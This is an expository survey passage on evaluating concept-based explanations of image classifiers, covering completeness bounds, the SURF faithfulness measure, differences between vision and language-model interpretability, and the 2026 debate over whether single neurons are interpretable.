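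Yeh and colleagues also searched for concept vectors that maximise completeness, with a penalty that keeps the vectors different from one another and close to real image patches. They tested the search on artificial pictures with up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. People who looked at the patches for each discovered concept identified all five relevant shapes, compared with an average of 3 for ACE and 3.9 for PCA. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the search produced 53 concepts, including grass, which mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

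Accuracy can stay the same even when a concept is missing. If the "ambulance" logit is 5, the toy classifier chooses "police van" whether its logit is 8 or 7, so leaving out the road doesn't change the prediction. The trained network can also compensate for a missing concept. If every police van in the data stands on a road, the network could learn to add the road's missing activation whenever it detects police lettering. Completeness therefore measures how much information the concepts carry about the label, and a high value doesn't mean that a person could infer the label from the concepts.

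### A bound from reconstruction error

In September 2026, Kůr and colleagues connected completeness to the reconstruction error that most discovery methods already minimise. They compare outputs instead of accuracy and define three errors, each a root mean square over many images:

- Reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and the activations rebuilt from the concepts.
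- Fidelity error is the difference between the classifier's output and the output that its own last part, the head, produces from the rebuilt activations.
- Completeness error is the smallest difference that any function of the concepts could achieve.

They proved that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L is the head's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in the activations. For a head that averages over *n* regions and then applies a label's weights, L is the length of the weight vector divided by √n. In the toy classifier this is √21 ÷ √4, or 2.29. The dictionary without the road has a reconstruction error of 4, so the bound is about 9.2. The actual fidelity error is only 1.

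Measuring completeness error requires more than one image, since a function that always returned 8 would match the first image's logit. A second image has part of another wheel, with activations (2, 0, 0), in place of the road. Its logit is 7, but its concept coefficients are the same as the first image's. No function can turn the same coefficients into both 8 and 7, so the best single prediction is 7.5. This is off by 0.5 for each image, which makes the completeness error 0.5. The fidelity error over both images is 0.71, and the bound is 6.5.

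The bound is loose because L is based on the worst case, in which the error is the same in every region and lies in the direction to which the head is most sensitive. In the toy example, the error is confined to one region and to the channel with the smallest weight. Kůr and colleagues measured the same effect on a ResNet-50 with five kinds of dictionary and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound at the averaged layer and about a tenth of it one step earlier, where errors in different regions partly cancel. Training new heads on the concepts reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%, so the heads they tried could not recover most of the missing output from the concepts.

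Therefore, if the reconstruction error and L are both small, the concepts are guaranteed to nearly reproduce the output, but they may also do so when the error is large. A small error doesn't guarantee that the concepts are meaningful, since even the toy classifier's plain channels have a reconstruction error of zero.

### The case against deletion tests

Researchers have more often tested concepts by deleting them, the same way they test heat maps. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025, presented at CVPR 2026) found that almost every team had designed its own version of this test. ACE covers the concept's pixels with grey, MCD paints in a substitute, HU-MCD masks the pixels inside the network, and CRAFT sets the concept's coefficient to zero. Kumar and Ahuja reject all of these tests for two reasons.

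One problem is that nobody knows how to delete a concept without changing anything else. In the toy classifier, blanking the wheel region lowers the logit by 2, but setting channel 1 to zero lowers it by 3 because that channel also encodes the road.

*Back to the Baseline* proves for heat maps that the choice of replacement matters even when the model is linear. Suppose the output is 2*a* + 3*b*, with *a* = 5 and *b* = 1. Replacing an input with zero changes the output by 10 for *a* and 3 for *b*, so a good map should rank *a* first. Adding the same amount of noise to either input changes the output more for *b*, which has the larger weight. Integrated gradients is among the best methods under the first test, as is the plain gradient under the second.

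Kumar and Ahuja also object that deletion creates inputs unlike real ones, on which a network may behave unpredictably. No standard replacement tested in *Back to the Baseline* both removed the information and kept the images realistic. With most of them, the classifier confidently chose a label even for an image made entirely of the replacement. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023), which tests its concepts by covering pixels, acknowledges as a limitation that the altered images differ from real ones.

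Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) showed in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that explanations computed from unrealistic inputs can be badly misleading. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to hide its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. The usual Shapley calculation, which combines the features of different people into artificial records, gave sex an importance of zero in the adjusted network. A version restricted to realistic records gave similar explanations for both networks.

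This evidence comes from pixels and census records, and it applies less well to concepts deleted from a classifier's last layer. Only a weighted sum follows that layer, and it is computed the same way for unrealistic activations as for real ones. It is still difficult to delete one concept without affecting others. But because deletion is an intervention, it can show that the output depends on whatever the researchers removed. Reproducing the output from concepts is not enough to establish this dependence, because a concept may predict the output without causing it.

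### The SURF measure

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a computation called a surrogate to get an output from the explanation, then compares that output with the classifier's. It makes no deletions. Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be simple because a person reading the explanation has to do something similar in their head. They also want it to use the importance scores that people see and to cover every label, not only the predicted one.

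Suppose a method gives label *i* a list of concepts with importances αᵢ₁, αᵢ₂ and so on, and the concepts' scores on an image are sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂ and so on. The surrogate logit is

ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁sᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂sᵢ₂ + …

The classifier's last layer already has this form, with one concept per label. Each concept vector is the label's weight vector scaled to length one, and the concept's importance is the weight vector's original length.

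SURF reports two errors. The logit error is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all images and labels. For the probability error, both sets of logits go through the softmax, which gives probabilities pᵢ and p̂ᵢ. The error for one image is

½ (|p₁ − p̂₁| + |p₂ − p̂₂| + …)

The probability error runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that would have to move between labels for the surrogate to match the classifier. If the classifier gives three labels 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the error is 0.3. Kumar and Ahuja use both this error and the average logit error because probabilities depend mostly on the top few labels, while the average logit error gives the predicted label no more weight than any other.

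### A check with random explanations

No one knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew. The first used the classifier's own last-layer weights, which explain that layer perfectly. The second kept those directions but drew the importances at random. The third drew both at random. They applied SURF and two earlier approaches, from ICE and ConceptSHAP, to a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object. ICE's approach rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the original head on them, while ConceptSHAP's uses a trained network to rebuild the activations.

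| Explanation | SURF | ICE's approach | ConceptSHAP's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Everything random | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

These are probability errors, so lower is better. Only SURF ranked the three correctly. The other approaches do not use the importances, so randomising them did not change the results.

ConceptSHAP's approach even gave the random explanation the best score. The cause is probably poor training more than a flaw in the definition of completeness, which assumes the best possible mapping. A mapping that recovers every logit should exist when the concepts are the classifier's own weights, but training didn't produce it. The check is also somewhat biased towards SURF, because the perfect explanation has the same form as SURF's surrogate.

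### Seven methods with five concepts per class

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven discovery methods on the same classifier. Only CDISCO is new here. It finds its vectors with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. Every method had five concepts per class, which for the sparse autoencoder meant 505 latents shared by all classes, with five active at a time.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top label |
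|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Even the best method puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong labels. CRAFT's probability error is almost the same as a completely random explanation's, but its surrogate's top label matches the classifier's for nine out of ten images.

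A surrogate can match the classifier's top label without matching its probabilities, because the top label depends only on which logit is largest. Suppose the classifier's logits are 8 for "police van", 5 for "ambulance" and 1 for "bus", and the surrogate's are 3, 2.8 and 2.9. Both rank "police van" first, but the classifier gives it a probability of 95% and the surrogate 37%, a probability error of 0.58. The surrogate also ranks "bus" above "ambulance". An explanation with perfect top-label agreement would therefore give a misleading answer to someone who asked why the van was not labeled an ambulance. In the benchmark, the correlation between the surrogate's ranking of the labels and the classifier's was 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder and at most 0.15 for the other methods.

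The ranking of the methods depends partly on the network and the task. On VGG11, the sparse autoencoder's probability error was 0.567, still the lowest, but its top label matched the classifier's only 62.4% of the time. On a network that predicts attributes of faces, MCD reproduced 96.6% of the attributes and the sparse autoencoder 81.9%. Adding concepts steadily improved only MCD and HU-MCD, and their gains soon levelled off. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated, while the other four methods barely improved or got worse on at least one error measure.

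### How much the scores prove

A poor SURF score can mean that the concepts are wrong or only that the importances are on the wrong scale. In the check with random importances, the directions were perfect and the top label was right 97.5% of the time, but the probability error was nearly as high as with random directions. This problem especially affects CRAFT because its importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance and were never meant as multipliers. In the toy classifier, the full dictionary has average coefficients of 1, 1 and 0.5 and Sobol indices of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. SURF would multiply each coefficient by its index and add the results to get a logit of 0.92 instead of 8, although the concepts reproduce the activations exactly. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated importances from the label's weights, which puts them on the right scale.

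People who see CRAFT's Sobol indices cannot work out the classifier's output from them. That is a fair criticism of CRAFT as an explanation of the logit, but it is not evidence that the classifier doesn't use CRAFT's concepts.

The benchmark also tests class-specific concepts on images from every class. CRAFT, ICE, CDISCO, MCD and HU-MCD extract the concepts for "police van" from pictures of police vans, but SURF uses those concepts to predict the "police van" logit for pictures of cats and pianos too. With 101 labels, 100 of the 101 surrogate logits for each image come from concepts found on other classes. Kumar and Ahuja give this as a main reason for the large errors. The sparse autoencoder learns from all classes at once, which matches the test better and explains some of its lead. Explaining why one label beat another requires reliable logits for both, but a user who only wants to know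 what the classifier detects in police vans may never need the "police van" logit for a picture of a piano.

SURF also works only at the final layer, where the logits are a linear function of the activations, so it cannot test concepts in earlier layers, such as the window and wheel units that feed GoogLeNet's car unit. At the final layer, the classifier's own weight vectors, one per label, get a perfect score as an explanation. They reproduce the "police van" logit exactly but do not separate the wheel from the lettering. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF alongside a test of whether people can understand the concepts.

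## How explaining image classifiers differs from studying token-sequence models

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis to study language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A vision transformer does much the same arithmetic on image patches as a language model does on tokens, but methods developed for one often need changes to work on the other.

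### Patches have no vocabulary

The language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. To study how it represents "wheel", a researcher can search a text collection for that token and find thousands of exact copies. An image patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are more than 10¹⁸⁴⁹ possible patches. Two photographs of the same wheel will almost never share a patch, because a slight change in the light changes most of the values. To find "wheel" in an image classifier, researchers have to supply photographs or outlines of wheels, or let an algorithm group similar activations and then name the groups.

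One way around this is to describe patches using words from a language model. In many systems that answer questions about pictures, a small network converts each patch's activations into a vector that a language model processes as if it were a word. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared these vectors with the activations of words in nearly three million image captions. A patch showing a clock on a tower might be closest to "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". On average across 15 models, this gave interpretable descriptions for 68% of patches. Two older methods, which compare each patch with the model's list of input or output tokens, did so for 32% and 24%.

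The 68% figure is generous because another language model judged the descriptions and accepted a patch if at least one of five words fitted, even if that word described something elsewhere in the image. The vectors also come from inside a language model, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary classifier's activations can be translated into words in the same way.

### A wheel has an outline, but a board position may not

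A person can outline a wheel in a photograph. Network Dissection relies on this when it compares a channel's mask with the pixels that people labelled "wheel". A sequence model, however, may represent something that no single token shows. The best-known example comes from Othello, a two-player board game.

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. At the start, D4 and E5 are white, and E4 and D5 are black. If black plays D3, the black discs on D3 and D5 trap the white disc on D4, which turns black. If white replies with C3, the white discs on C3 and E5 trap D4, which turns white again. The disc on D4 has now changed colour twice, but the record of the game is only "D3, C3". D4 will never appear in the record, because it is occupied from the start and no one can play there.

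*Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model was trained only to predict the next move and never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a second version, trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, had an error rate of 0.02%.

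The team trained small two-layer networks to predict from Othello-GPT's activations whether each board square was black, white or empty. In the best layer, these networks were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with roughly 25% when Othello-GPT had random weights. Linear classifiers were wrong about 20% of the time, so it looked as if the board had no concept vectors.

Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. Linear classifiers trained to read the board from the model's activations were less accurate when the discs were labelled "black" and "white". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the labels "mine" and "yours" instead, and linear classifiers were then more than 99% accurate in the later layers. A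 concept vector may likewise fail in an image classifier because the network uses different categories from the user.

Kenneth Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used the board. They picked a square and adjusted the activations until the two-layer network classified it as holding a disc of the other colour. Then they ran the rest of the model and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game could reach.

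Few tests on image classifiers are as conclusive as the Othello test, because the rules of Othello determine exactly which predictions should change, while no rule determines how far the "police van" logit should fall for a van without wheels. Ordinary text has no such rules either, so this advantage comes from studying games, not sequence models in general. Some visual concepts, such as symmetry and the number of wheels, have no outline because they are properties of a whole picture, much as a board position is a property of a whole game.

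### One label or a prediction at every position

An image classifier computes one set of label scores for a whole image, while a language model scores every token in its vocabulary at every position in a text. Given "The van lost a wheel", it predicts what follows "The", then what follows "The van", and so on. Researchers can therefore choose the position whose prediction they want to explain. They can also use a technique called the logit lens, which applies the output layer to an earlier layer's activations, to see which token scores highest at that stage.

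In a vision transformer, normally only the classification token produces an output, but researchers have tried applying the classification layer to each patch. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, patches on the cat were labelled "cat" and patches on the toilet "toilet", although the model had never been trained to label patches. This method can only produce labels from the classifier's fixed list. In one picture of a green apple, the centre was labelled "bagel". Models such as CLIP have no fixed list, because they output a vector that is compared with the vectors of captions.

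Because an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, we only need to compare two logits to explain why it chose "police van" and not "ambulance". A language model completing "The photograph shows a" might reasonably continue with "police", "white" or "van", so a low score for "van" may only mean that another suitable word is likely to come before it.

### Which positions can affect which

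In a GPT-type language model, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. At "van" in "The van lost a wheel", the activations can't contain information from "wheel", which comes later. This helps researchers narrow down where a piece of information entered. In a vision transformer, every patch can receive information from every other patch from the first attention layer onwards, so the activations at a patch of sky may contain information about a wheel. In a convolutional network, the size of the filters limits this mixing in the early layers.

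The number of connections grows quickly with the number of positions. In a language model where each token can be affected only by itself and earlier tokens, a ten-token sentence has 55 connections. A vision transformer with 196 patches and a classification token doesn't have this restriction, so it has 197 × 197 = 38,809. The restriction accounts for only about a factor of two. Most of the difference comes from length, since circuit studies of language models typically use short texts.

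Vision researchers have had to simplify their methods. The residual replacement model, which traced "freight car" back to latents for graffiti, containers and wheels, averages each latent over all patches. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, this made the calculation about 200 times faster, so it takes a few seconds per image. However, the circuit no longer shows where in the image each latent is active. The car unit in InceptionV1 responds to windows above wheels, and an averaged wheel latent couldn't distinguish that arrangement from wheels above windows.

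Some language models, such as BERT, also let every token receive information from both directions, so not all of this is a difference between pictures and text.

### Swapping a word and removing a wheel

Many experiments on language models use two sentences that differ in one word, such as "The van lost a wheel" and "The van lost a door". The researcher runs the model on both, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the prediction changes back to what it was in the first run. If "wheel" and "door" are each a single token, all the other tokens in the two sentences are identical.

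It is harder to change one element cleanly in a photograph than in a token sequence. Removing a wheel from a photograph of a van means filling in what was behind it, then correcting its shadow and the van's posture. Klotz and colleagues give this as a main reason why evaluations of vision SAEs still rely on selected examples and on indirect measures such as reconstruction error. These measures don't require editing the image, so researchers could adopt them directly from work on language models. To test whether a latent responds to one attribute, researchers needed the specially made image pairs in synCUB and synCOCO.

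Swapping one word in a sentence can change more than the meaning. "Door" and "wheel", for example, also differ in how often they follow "lost a". Still, such pairs are much easier to make for text than for images. A text researcher can write a hundred in an afternoon, while a vision researcher needs an image editor and someone to check the results.

### Hundreds of active latents per patch

SAEs trained on images also behave differently from those trained on text. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open-source toolkit for studying vision and video transformers, which includes more than 80 trained SAEs. In SAEs for GPT-2 Small, between 12 and 74 latents are active per token. In the toolkit's SAEs for CLIP-B/32, a version of CLIP with 32-by-32-pixel patches, more than 500 were active per patch with comparable reconstruction quality. Limiting the number to 64 or 128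 still left latents that responded to several unrelated things.

This matters because the appeal of an SAE is that a person needs to look at only a few latents. Joseph and colleagues offer four possible explanations. The first is that images contain more information per item than text, or information with a different distribution. Word frequencies follow a power law, in which a few words are very common and most are rare, but visual features may not.

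A second explanation is the size of the patches. CLIP-B/32 divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens. At 500 latents per patch, the total for an image is about 25,000, which is within the range of about 12,000 to 76,000 for 1,024 tokens. This comparison assumes that a photograph should be as complicated as 1,024 tokens of text, or several paragraphs, which the data don't establish. Comparing versions of the same model with different patch sizes would be a better test.

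The third explanation concerns the classification token, which has to summarise the whole image. In an SAE for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator, 122,631 latents were active for this token. Joseph and colleagues divide this total by the number of image patches, which gives about 479 per patch, and then adjust for the length of a text input. The result, about 120, is still above the range for GPT-2 Small. In their own SAEs, the classification token used more of the dictionary in deeper layers, while ordinary patches used less, as information moved from the patches to the token. The right number of active latents may therefore depend on the layer and the type of token.

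Finally, researchers designed these SAE training methods for use on language models, and methods designed for images might need fewer latents. Some results from Chiaburu and colleagues support this. Their SAEs with a sparsity penalty kept about half of all latents active. An SAE based on matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to account for what the earlier ones left over, used only 0.8% of its latents and still reconstructed 89% to 99% of the variance. Chiaburu and colleagues tested different networks from those in *Prisma*, so their results don't settle whether the same holds there, but they do show that the training method can greatly change the number of active latents.

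Joseph and colleagues also found that replacing CLIP's activations with an SAE's reconstruction sometimes slightly improved the model's predictions, especially for the classification token in later layers. They suggest that the SAE removes noise. If so, the SAE can leave out some of what causes the model's mistakes, which makes it harder to use the SAE to explain them.

### Scoring a latent through captions

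A latent in a language model responds to tokens, so a second language model can process those tokens and suggest what they have in common. Chiaburu and colleagues were working with images, so they had to use a captioning model to convert the pictures into text for the language model.

Their checks suggest that the captions carry useful information. With one SAE for birds, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.35, and it fell to −0.01 when the team shuffled the captions. In the small survey with two latents, the language model also predicted the activations better than people did, scoring 0.66 against their 0.51 for "branches" and 0.88 against 0.63 for "water".

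Each caption describes only one of 16 squares, and a square covers a dozen or more patches. If a wheel lies across four squares, the captioning model might describe four dark curved edges and never mention a wheel. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the resulting explanations mostly used generic terms. A low score may mean that the latent has no clear meaning, or only that the captions left out its meaning. Text doesn't have this problem, although an earlier study of a language model reported an average of only about 0.15 on a similar score. The two figures come from different SAEs and judges, so they don't show that visual latents are clearer. Newer models that process images directly could make the captions unnecessary.

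### Are the differences minor?

Ideas have moved in both directions between research on image classifiers and on language models. The study of circuits began with InceptionV1 and then became a major approach to language models. TCAV's early draft added a concept vector to a classifier's activations and measured the effect on the label. Researchers now use much the same technique, called steering, to change what language models write. After SAEs succeeded on language models, Gorton applied them to InceptionV1, where they also split some units with several meanings into latents with fewer.

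Some researchers conclude from this exchange that the differences are minor. They think interpretability methods will eventually have to work on images, but they see little reason to expect that images need fundamentally different methods. In their view, the urgent problem is to show that detailed study of a network's internals is useful at all, and language models are as suitable for that as any other models.

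Others think researchers could learn things from image models that are harder to see in language models. Image generators can be much smaller than language models of comparable ability, so there is less to interpret. The people who write text have also already divided it into concepts, which encourages researchers to look only for features that have a name. A network trained on images without text may divide the world differently, and a method that works on its unnamed features might also find features in language models that researchers have overlooked.

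The evidence suggests that the mathematical methods used on token-sequence models carry over to image classifiers more easily than the evaluation methods do. Dictionary learning, gradient-based methods and circuit analysis needed only modest changes to work on image patches. But naming a visual feature, or changing it without changing anything else, is still much harder than doing the same in text. Checking whether an explanation is right requires both.

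### The return to single neurons in 2026

SAEs became popular in both fields because single units seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata reexamined the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the unit also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activation.

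Cammarata also rejects the best-known example of superposition, in which InceptionV1 spreads information about cars over several dog units. Superposition would be useful to the network only if later units recovered the car information from those dog units, and Cammarata found none that did.

The strongest part of the argument is an experiment on image classifiers. Almost none of the units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with a modernised architecture but the same size and training data, and judged 99% to 100% of its last-layer units easy to interpret. Over a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had broader units, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. Superposition predicts that smaller networks would instead mix more unrelated things in each unit.

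In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures of meanings seem to have grown from a single meaning. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

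Cammarata notes that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thought its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose. He also thought several of the examples still looked polysemantic. Defining a concept raises the same difficulty, because a broad enough description will cover almost any set of images.

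The headline comparison with earlier work is also unreliable. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable, since the models and the criteria differ. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70%.

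A description is more convincing if it predicts what a neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Given only a neuron's description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy which passages would activate the neuron, though the alternatives were random text, which makes the task easier. New text written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

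Tigges and colleagues also addressed the old objection that strong activations are unrepresentative. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so weak responses matter little on average in this model. The same may not hold for an image classifier. In the toy classifier, channel 1's weaker response to the road supplied an eighth of the logit. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

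One can also interpret a neuron by what it adds to the output instead of what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done at Anthropic, describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active both for a password-cracking program and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely, since the program is called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This analysis depends on a large output vocabulary. In an image classifier, one can translate a channel's contribution only into the classifier's labels, which may not include a word for what the channel detects.

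Other work from 2026 is divided on this question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do, which removes one reason for training SAEs. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still treats neurons as polysemantic, each contributing to several features depending on the context. For vision transformers, blind ratings in the residual replacement model study also favour SAE latents over raw units. That study took its latents from the residual stream, to which all layers add their output, while the new argument concerns neurons inside the layers, so both results may be right.

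Readable neurons are useful even if they don't explain everything. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda has a deeper worry about completeness. Two neurons with correct, harmless descriptions could do something harmful in combination, and the descriptions would not reveal it.
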